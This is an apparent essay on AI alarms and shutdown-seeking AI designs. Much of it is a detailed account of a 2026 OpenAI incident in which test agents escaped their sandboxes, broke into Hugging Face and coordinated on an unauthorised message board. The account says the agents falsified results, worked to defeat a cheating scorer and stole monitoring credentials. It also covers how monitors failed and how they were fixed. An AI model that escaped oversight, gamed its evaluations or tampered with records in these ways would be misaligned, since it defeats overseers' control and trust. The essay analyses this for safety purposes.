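People may want to restart an AI that has shut itself down, and the AI may expect this. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences for the time it was off, especially if it had other goals to return to. They think an AI seeking permanent shutdown might have less reason to do this. But commenters on the forum draft pointed out that such an AI would have a reason to stop anyone from reviving it, for example by starting a nuclear war before it shut down.

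Goldstein and Robinson discuss a related case, in which an AI considers disempowering humanity because it fears that its first attempt at shutdown might fail. They reply that trying to shut down would be more reliable, since people might stop the AI if it attacked them. They add that people who noticed an attack could let the AI shut down immediately. These replies are in tension, because if people respond to a failed attack with the shutdown the AI wanted anyway, the AI may lose little more than time by attacking.

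A better answer is to make the AI care only about reaching its next shutdown, not about what happens afterwards. Such an AI would press the button at the first opportunity. Zhang has something like this in mind, and Conitzer's request for a quick and graceful shutdown suggests a similar goal. But this goal is more specific than being shut down. One of Zhang's critics argued that developers who could control an AI's goals this precisely could make it safe directly. That may be too strong, because a narrow goal could still be easier to instil than human values, but every added condition makes the proposal more complicated.

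The AI might also create other AIs to help it reach the button, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI would face the same risks as human developers, so it would probably design its helpers to seek shutdown too. This is one of their weaker replies, because human developers have to live with what they build, whereas an AI about to switch itself off needs its helpers to behave only until then.

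### Getting useful work done

An AI that spends all its time trying to open a safe would be hard to sell, but Conitzer thinks developers could arrange the barriers so that the AI's best strategy is to try briefly, give up and do its job. Suppose again that the job takes 10 hours and that the AI wants to shut down as soon as possible. If each hour of hacking has an independent 1% chance of opening the safe, hacking will take 100 hours on average, so the AI does the job. If the chance rises to 20%, hacking will take only 5 hours on average, so the AI hacks instead.

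The AI switches from working to hacking when its chance of hacking successfully reaches 10% per hour. For a 100-hour job, it would switch at 1%. Job length therefore helps set the alarm's threshold, so a developer who assigned shorter jobs to get more work out of the AI would also make the alarm less sensitive.

Zhang raises the more basic problem that there may be no suitable barrier. Any puzzle hard enough to let a useful AI keep working might be too hard to catch a dangerous one in time. Hacking may already be such a case, because skill at programming also helps a model break into computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened test network without help, so a shutdown-seeking version might get past many barriers on its first day.

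Withholding shutdown until the AI has finished its work is also a kind of threat. A commenter on Zhang's post argued that a clever AI might refuse to work so that people would have no reason to create AIs like it. Zhang replied that the AI should also value the task for its own sake, but less than shutting down. Conitzer's secondary goal serves the same purpose. Giving the AI both goals is probably the better design, though developers then have to instil both with the right priority.

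Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that works well for years before it finds a way to shut down. The barriers should therefore be ones that an AI beats either immediately or never.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding some of the drawbacks by using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to check that the process is safe, and then releasing AIs with other goals. The released AIs would have no reason to manipulate people into switching them off, but would also lack a built-in tripwire.

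The commenter who had called the arrangement a threat proposed a version in which the AI does no useful work. Developers would train increasingly capable AIs to want only to be shut down. If one escaped its barriers and switched itself off, they would know to stop until they could make such systems safe. The commenter doubted that even this would work, but Zhang preferred it to the original proposal because it needed fewer assumptions. A developer could try it on a copy of each new model before release. Reaching the button would be a clear warning, but a copy might fail to reach it because it lacked either the ability or the goal.

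## The alarms in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

An incident between May and July 2026 tested OpenAI's alarms. During tests of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had received signs of trouble three times before the break-in, and each time testing continued or soon resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to build a working attack that exploits a known software flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they shared their discoveries on an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there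 were among the unsolved 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them were looking for clues about how the test was scored. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

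### Seven weeks of signals

| Date in 2026 | What the signal showed | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Scanning of OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff, through a security tool | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
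| 5 July | An outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator access | Incident responders | Took the affected service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion itself | Hugging Face's security team | Shut the agents out, then disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the tests, and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

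These alarms came before the agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face on 11 July. The May sighting came 46 days earlier, the June alert 14 days earlier and the 5 July alert 6 days earlier.

Somebody noticed the board about two weeks after the agents posted their first message on 12 May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not explain what the team that saw it concluded or whom the team told. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

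The alert on 27 June came a day after agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. Responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Sabin (2026) reports the same decision in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. A likely explanation is that people expect hacking during a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The staff knew what had caused the alert and thought they could tolerate the cause, so they did not mistake a real alarm for a false one.

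Late on 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the same service that it stopped working. Responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a takeover. They cut off the agents' access, fixed the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps would have been sensible against an ordinary intruder, but the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the repair did not change what had led them to seek internet access. On 7 July the company approved a restart and began launching tens of thousands of agents. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route.

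By July, OpenAI's staff had found the message board twice, in May and in June, but apparently neither finding had reached the people who decided how to respond that month.

### Discovery by way of a second attack

OpenAI describes no alert of its own during the three days of the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the attack and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

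An alarm about a separate attack finally led OpenAI to the truth about the one on Hugging Face. By 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 (UTC), and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that ran the sandboxed software. Sabin notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but Babcock and colleagues had recommended a security boundary between an AI and its tripwires to keep the AI from reaching things like these.

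The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

In the first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the account left out the earlier signals, which OpenAI described in August.

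### Missing sensors

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. It did not use them on these evaluations, so nobody was reading the agents' reasoning as they tried to find ways into computer systems.

The gap in detection extended beyond one test. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission took place without OpenAI's knowledge. In June, OpenAI's agents also broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but did not reach anyone's medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian officials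 learned of this almost three months later. Some of that delay was due to slow disclosure rather than slow detection. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

OpenAI's executives may have known that the monitors were missing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed senior executives to say that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet release dates, and they added no new security measures.

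### Safeguards switched off for the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without many of the protections in its products to find out the full extent of what the models could do. The agents had no classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests, no standard instructions telling them to stay within bounds, and no "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI later tested some of these protections. It found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

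Some protections have to be off in a capability test. But a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't limit the model, so testers can leave it on and still measure the model's full ability. OpenAI could have kept such a monitor running while turning off the protections that restrict what the model does.

OpenAI says its hacking classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But hacking was the assigned task, so the classifiers would also have flagged agents that were following the rules. An alarm for a hacking test has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. This is a much narrower problem than detecting hacking in general, and a list of permitted targets solves a good part of it.

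### What the agents did to evade detection

According to the bypass argument, capable systems will hide from their alarms, and these agents did try to fool some automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past security systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because one was blocking their next step. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and the clearest examples of this were fairly minor deceptions aimed at Hugging Face.

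None of this explains why the early warnings failed. By 27 June, staff had detected the agents' activity and traced it to its source, so better concealment would not have changed the decision to carry on or the decision to restart on 7 July.

However, the agents' behaviour weakens two of the reasons for optimism about alarms. One is deterrence, the hope that a system will behave well everywhere if it doesn't know what will set off an alarm. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would search the record of their work for signs of cheating. They went on cheating anyway and put a great deal of effort into defeating this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records.

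The other is that a system may get only one attempt against a detector it has never seen. These agents pooled their attempts. Some, often ones with little working time left, agreed to end their runs early, at the risk of failing their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent that still had a great deal of time left decided that its own chances were probably already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational". Pooling let the group learn from experiments that would have been useless to a lone agent because they ended its run. The investigators saw no sign by 13 July that the group had found a general way to fool the scorer, but the experiments did reveal part of how the scoring program ran.

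The agents could also have raised the alarm themselves, since many recognised that the attack was outside their task and a few refused to take part, but none of them told a human. Investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A clearly marked way to contact staff would take little effort to add, though it is hard to know how many agents would use it.

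### What outsiders could check

Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee carried out the investigation and spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,200 agents that had used the message board. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. These statements could both be true if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what the agents' tools returned, even when what they returned was false. But the false results would still have misled any monitor that relied on them.

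The falsified results the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of its record. They could not rule out subtler changes, which would be designed to be hard to see. Their automated search also missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence. Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the systems that held it a day earlier. The investigators think important changes to the board are unlikely.

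Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed lies.

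OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could examine. It set the period they could study as 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript came from 7 July or later. It could redact anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They could request data but not collect it themselves. However, OpenAI extended the original two-day visit and supplied a much larger set of transcripts when the investigators pointed out gaps in the first.

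The agreed list of questions was the most important limit on judging the alarms. It covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

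The public record describes the agents' thinking in great detail but includes very little of the staff's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. The criticism is fair because people made the decision on 27 June, and it is hard to fix a mistake without knowing why people made it.

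### A monitor judged in hindsight

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they were trying to falsify other records.

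It is still weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, it was in effect tested on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. The next group of agents may misbehave in a way that nobody has thought to look for, or may write down less of their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already does in some tests.

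The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a company launches 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in every thousand. Staff would receive 20 false pages. If each took 30 minutes to dismiss, they would spend ten hours on them, and might not be very attentive by the time a real alert arrived.

A page also only notifies staff and does not itself stop a run. OpenAI's staff had received a genuine alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so one more day's notice would have helped only if they had responded differently than they did to that alert.

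OpenAI could test the claim more fairly by applying the monitor, without further changes, to records of other incidents that nobody had used to improve it, mixed with a large number of ordinary runs. The break-in at the Australian portal might be a suitable case. The share of incidents the monitor caught and the share of ordinary runs it flagged would be much better evidence of how well it works than one success in hindsight.

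### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has addressed the missing sensors most directly. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of Astra's class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and recipients can end the experiment. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, the two time limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

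An hour is still a long time for agents that work this fast. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first successful theft of data. The new timetable can therefore prevent such a breach only if the alarm goes off earlier, for example at the forbidden internet access on 8 July.

The pause rule also shifts the burden of proof. On 27 June the staff had established that the alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is still working out which behaviours belong at each severity level, and it will also need a clear definition of a false alert. Otherwise, someone who expects agents to scan networks during a hacking test might call the June alert false and let the run continue, as before.

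Other new rules will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The rule on restarts may matter as much as the time limits, because the tests that led to the breach began with an approved restart. If restarting had required explaining why the agents had broken in, as well as fixing the hole they had used, someone might have connected the outage with the message board.

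OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research systems, and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work. The July agents gathered passwords and keys wherever they could find them, so a fake key might have exposed them early, though an agent that shared its discoveries could also have warned the others about it.

OpenAI is building tools for rapid shutdown, which would let responders halt every run of a particular test or kind of agent at once. The shutdown in July was slow. Responders began to stop ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked new runs by the next day, but they did not report until 23 July that the research model and closely related models had been shut down. On 29 July, they found another version still running.

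## Whether people act when an alarm sounds

In June 2026 OpenAI's staff received a genuine alert and traced it to its source, but let the test continue. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms is about why groups of sensible people behave this way, and its argument starts with an experiment involving smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

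If each of three students had an independent 75% chance of acting, at least one would act 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but someone acted in only three groups in eight. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person pretends to be calm while glancing at the others, and mistakes their pretense for real calm.

Yudkowsky argues that people misunderstand why they hesitate. Someone who sees smoke under a door and stays seated may think they stayed because they were unsure there was a fire. But the same person will leave when an alarm rings, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. If doubt kept people seated, they would be less likely to leave for an alarm than for smoke. He concludes that they stay because they fear looking foolish, and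 that an alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that the others have heard it too.

### Why the signs stay arguable

The essay gives several reasons why no public sign will settle the matter before AGI is running, some of them from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he oversaw the first one. Both men were at the front of their fields, and everyone else had even less to go on. Most people judge the timing of a breakthrough by what they know themselves, when it depends on what the best-informed people know.

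The essay argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. It doesn't claim that "fifty years" always means two, and two striking cases can't show how often experts are this wrong.

Other reasons are specific to AI. When a computer first does something impressive, it may mean that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than anyone thought. The second explanation is often right, because the first tasks computers master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Much of what people learned when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 was about chess. Researchers also can't judge progress by how hard their work feels, because people at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard. Yudkowsky estimated that a student in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

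He also thought most confident forecasts had no real model behind them. At one conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90% on a language test called Winograd schemas, on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

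A survey of 352 researchers had a similar problem. Asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Those asked the same thing about every "task" gave 44 years. (Some of the gap may come from the order of the questions, since the first group had already answered several about particular jobs.)

The essay ends by predicting that incompetent institutions will stay incompetent after they fail, which it calls the law of continued failure. For example, a country that carelessly protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of them, because a country able to learn that lesson would have chosen better passwords to begin with. By the same logic, people who need a shock before they will prepare for AI probably won't prepare well after the shock.

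### Grace's reply

The researcher Katja Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. A person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stayed in the smoke. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when someone in a vest told them to. These demonstrations had only a handful of participants, so they can't show how often people respond this way, but they do show that an alarm can fail to get a group to act.

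Grace thinks real alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and the noise is horrible enough to make people want to leave. In a school or dormitory, an authority has decided that everyone must go out, and anyone who stays behind has to argue about it. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason to look for a fire without admitting they are afraid. Most of these effects can be stronger or weaker, and they don't require everyone to be convinced at once.

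In her view, groups usually respond to danger through accumulating evidence, discussion, and a few people who speak early and put up with the embarrassment. Smaller groups of scientists were worried about ozone depletion before the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that chemicals were causing it, after which several countries banned the chemicals. Concern about splicing genes between organisms also began with a few people, and other scientists opposed them right up to the Asilomar conference on the issue. Even a signal as clear as Hiroshima had not produced a Japanese surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

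Her examples lean towards dangers that people eventually dealt with, and she admits that this process doesn't look clearly adequate for AI. She also points out that people build fire alarms. Before there is any fire, someone decides how much smoke should trigger the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds, so nobody can mistake the decision for panic. If-then commitments are meant to do the same for AI.

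### What they disagree about

Yudkowsky and Grace both think shame makes people less cautious than they should be, and Grace doesn't predict that an alarm for AGI will come. They disagree about what happens without one. Yudkowsky expects people to stay in roughly the same nervous uncertainty until very near the end, so anyone waiting for permission to act will wait too long. Grace expects concern and action to ratchet up, though more slowly than they should, and thinks people can speed this up by making it less embarrassing to be worried.

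A run of ambiguous warnings should therefore leave people about where they started if Yudkowsky is right, and noticeably closer to acting if Grace is. It is also possible that neither is completely right, and that the ratchet works but AI moves faster. The time the ratchet takes is part of the response time, and a response that takes ten years would come too late for a danger that arrives in two.

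The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of the essay, which is about whether AGI is near, because most of the warnings were about dangers from existing systems. They are a better test of the wider idea that no sign will be clear enough to act on.

### A summer of warnings

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the disclosures that increased pressure for a slowdown. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of faster progress, called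 it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that this could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

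The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A rough count from the first evening, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees hadn't signed at that point, but the small percentages understate the letter's weight because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

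The letter worked partly like a fire alarm, without any new evidence about AI. An engineer who was privately worried could now see that many colleagues and rivals were worried too, and that they knew about one another. Grace had predicted that this kind of common knowledge was more likely to come from a change in the social situation than from a particular advance in AI. But the letter only made it common knowledge that preparing for a slowdown was respectable, which is much weaker than an agreement that it was time for one.

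### The letter's critics

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024", meaning it was too soft for 2026. Its opening line says that AI could create a dramatically better future but this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring.

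He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which he suspected was chosen so that the public would think of today's security breaches and the signatories would think of human extinction. He thought better security and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signers. He is probably right about the signers. But the need for soft wording also supports Yudkowsky's argument, since it suggests that even people who thought the danger was extreme expected to lose allies by saying so.

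Critics on the other side saw the letter as a first step to international tyranny, or as a way for AI companies to protect their profits. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, raised the more practical problem that rivals who agree to slow down together may violate competition law.

The general public seems less embarrassed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

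Pluralistic ignorance depends on people hiding their concern from one another, so it seems unlikely to still be the main obstacle when pollsters keep publishing majorities like these. In his essay, Yudkowsky expected people to reach this stage very late, if at all. Either he was too pessimistic about what people would dare to say, or the end is close, and we can't tell which from the polls. The polls also don't measure what people would give up to slow AI down. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving up anything, but acting on that view could mean financial losses, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

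### How OpenAI responded to a Critical rating

Astra was a direct test of whether OpenAI would keep a promise. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release |
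| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety, so the pause was more than symbolic.

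It is less clear that this was the halt OpenAI had promised. OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue where the work met the new security rules, so development slowed but did not stop. However, the promise required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the right standards, and the company can argue that it began doing this on 7 August. The framework set no minimum length for the halt and left OpenAI to write its own conditions for restarting. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model became Critical, but Astra arrived before the update.

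The Hugging Face break-in may have slowed OpenAI more than the threshold did. In its September account, OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks after the break-in to harden its systems, although in August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. If the break-in was the main reason for the delay, a capability test alone might have led to a shorter one.

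The delay led to better protection. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident with decoy targets. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

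The alarm therefore changed the terms of the release much more than the date. A supporter of if-then commitments could fairly call this a success, because the commitments are meant to get protections in place, and a developer that has them is free to go ahead. The weak point is that OpenAI itself decided that the protections for its own product were sufficient, and on the day of release it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model.

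### An order from the government

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar abilities.

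This fits Grace's account of authority much better than the idea that nobody will act until the evidence is beyond dispute. Once the order came, nobody at Anthropic had to decide whether they were frightened enough to withdraw a product, just as a student in a dormitory doesn't have to decide whether the alarm is real.

The order was a poor alarm in other respects. Nolan describes an administration that restricted and released models with few rules and little transparency. Developers can't prepare for an unpublished threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the models came back after 19 days because somebody had dealt with the danger or because it had never been serious, so they learn little about how to respond next time.

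### Competition

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for linking pauses to capability tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Acting on this general agreement is difficult because each expert could interpret "sufficiently" differently, and because the first laboratory to pause could lose out to the others.

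Suppose two companies each value racing while the other slows down at 10, slowing together at 8, racing together at 4, and slowing alone at 1. Each company does better by racing, whether the other slows (10 against 8) or races (4 against 1). Both therefore race and get 4, although both would prefer to slow together and get 8.

If racing carried an expected penalty of more than 3, slowing would instead be the better choice whatever the other company did. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that secretly raced, the penalty for those caught would have to be more than 6. The letter's signatories therefore wanted tools in large part for verification, and the need for it was a large part of why they went to a government.

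Slowing down alone has been easier than the example suggests. OpenAI paused for two weeks and Anthropic delayed a model by at least six weeks, without waiting for others. Competition seems to leave room for pauses of a few weeks, but the proposals for a longer slowdown all depend on agreement. Just after OpenAI released its most capable model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

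On 4 September, the day after that release, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI made its own proposal 87 days later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise in steps as people became more confident in safety. At each step, developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model.

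This is a larger concession than the July letter because it accepts that there should be limits, as well as tools to impose them. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check, which are the parts companies would fight over. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity (how well a model predicts text). Perplexity would miss dangerous gains from better supporting software, such as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at exploiting software flaws.

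### Disputes over whether a threshold was crossed

A company can also avoid a promised response by disagreeing that the condition has been met. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, several experts argued that the models responsible had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Wildeford asked how the threshold could work if the incident didn't cross it. OpenAI didn't answer directly, but on 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

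The wording of the Critical threshold allowed either reading. One way to reach Critical requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading made the models Critical, but he acknowledged the phrase might require a more serious kind of flaw than the agents had used. The other way requires a new strategy against a "hardened" target, with no standard for how new the strategy or how hardened the target must be.

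In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. The phrase OpenAI relied on appears in the framework's description of the risk. The framework's list of required safeguards includes this protection for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it makes a firm requirement depend on an ability for which the framework sets no threshold.

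Yudkowsky predicted these arguments, but he expected them to happen because nobody had said in advance what would count. OpenAI had said so in writing, and people still argued. Advance agreement narrows the dispute only as far as the wording is precise. "Reaches administrator access on this test network in at least half of its attempts" would have been much harder to argue about than "hardened", though a model could also have more easily passed or failed it for irrelevant reasons.

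The response to an alarm also depends on who is left to judge it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Rewriting the threshold

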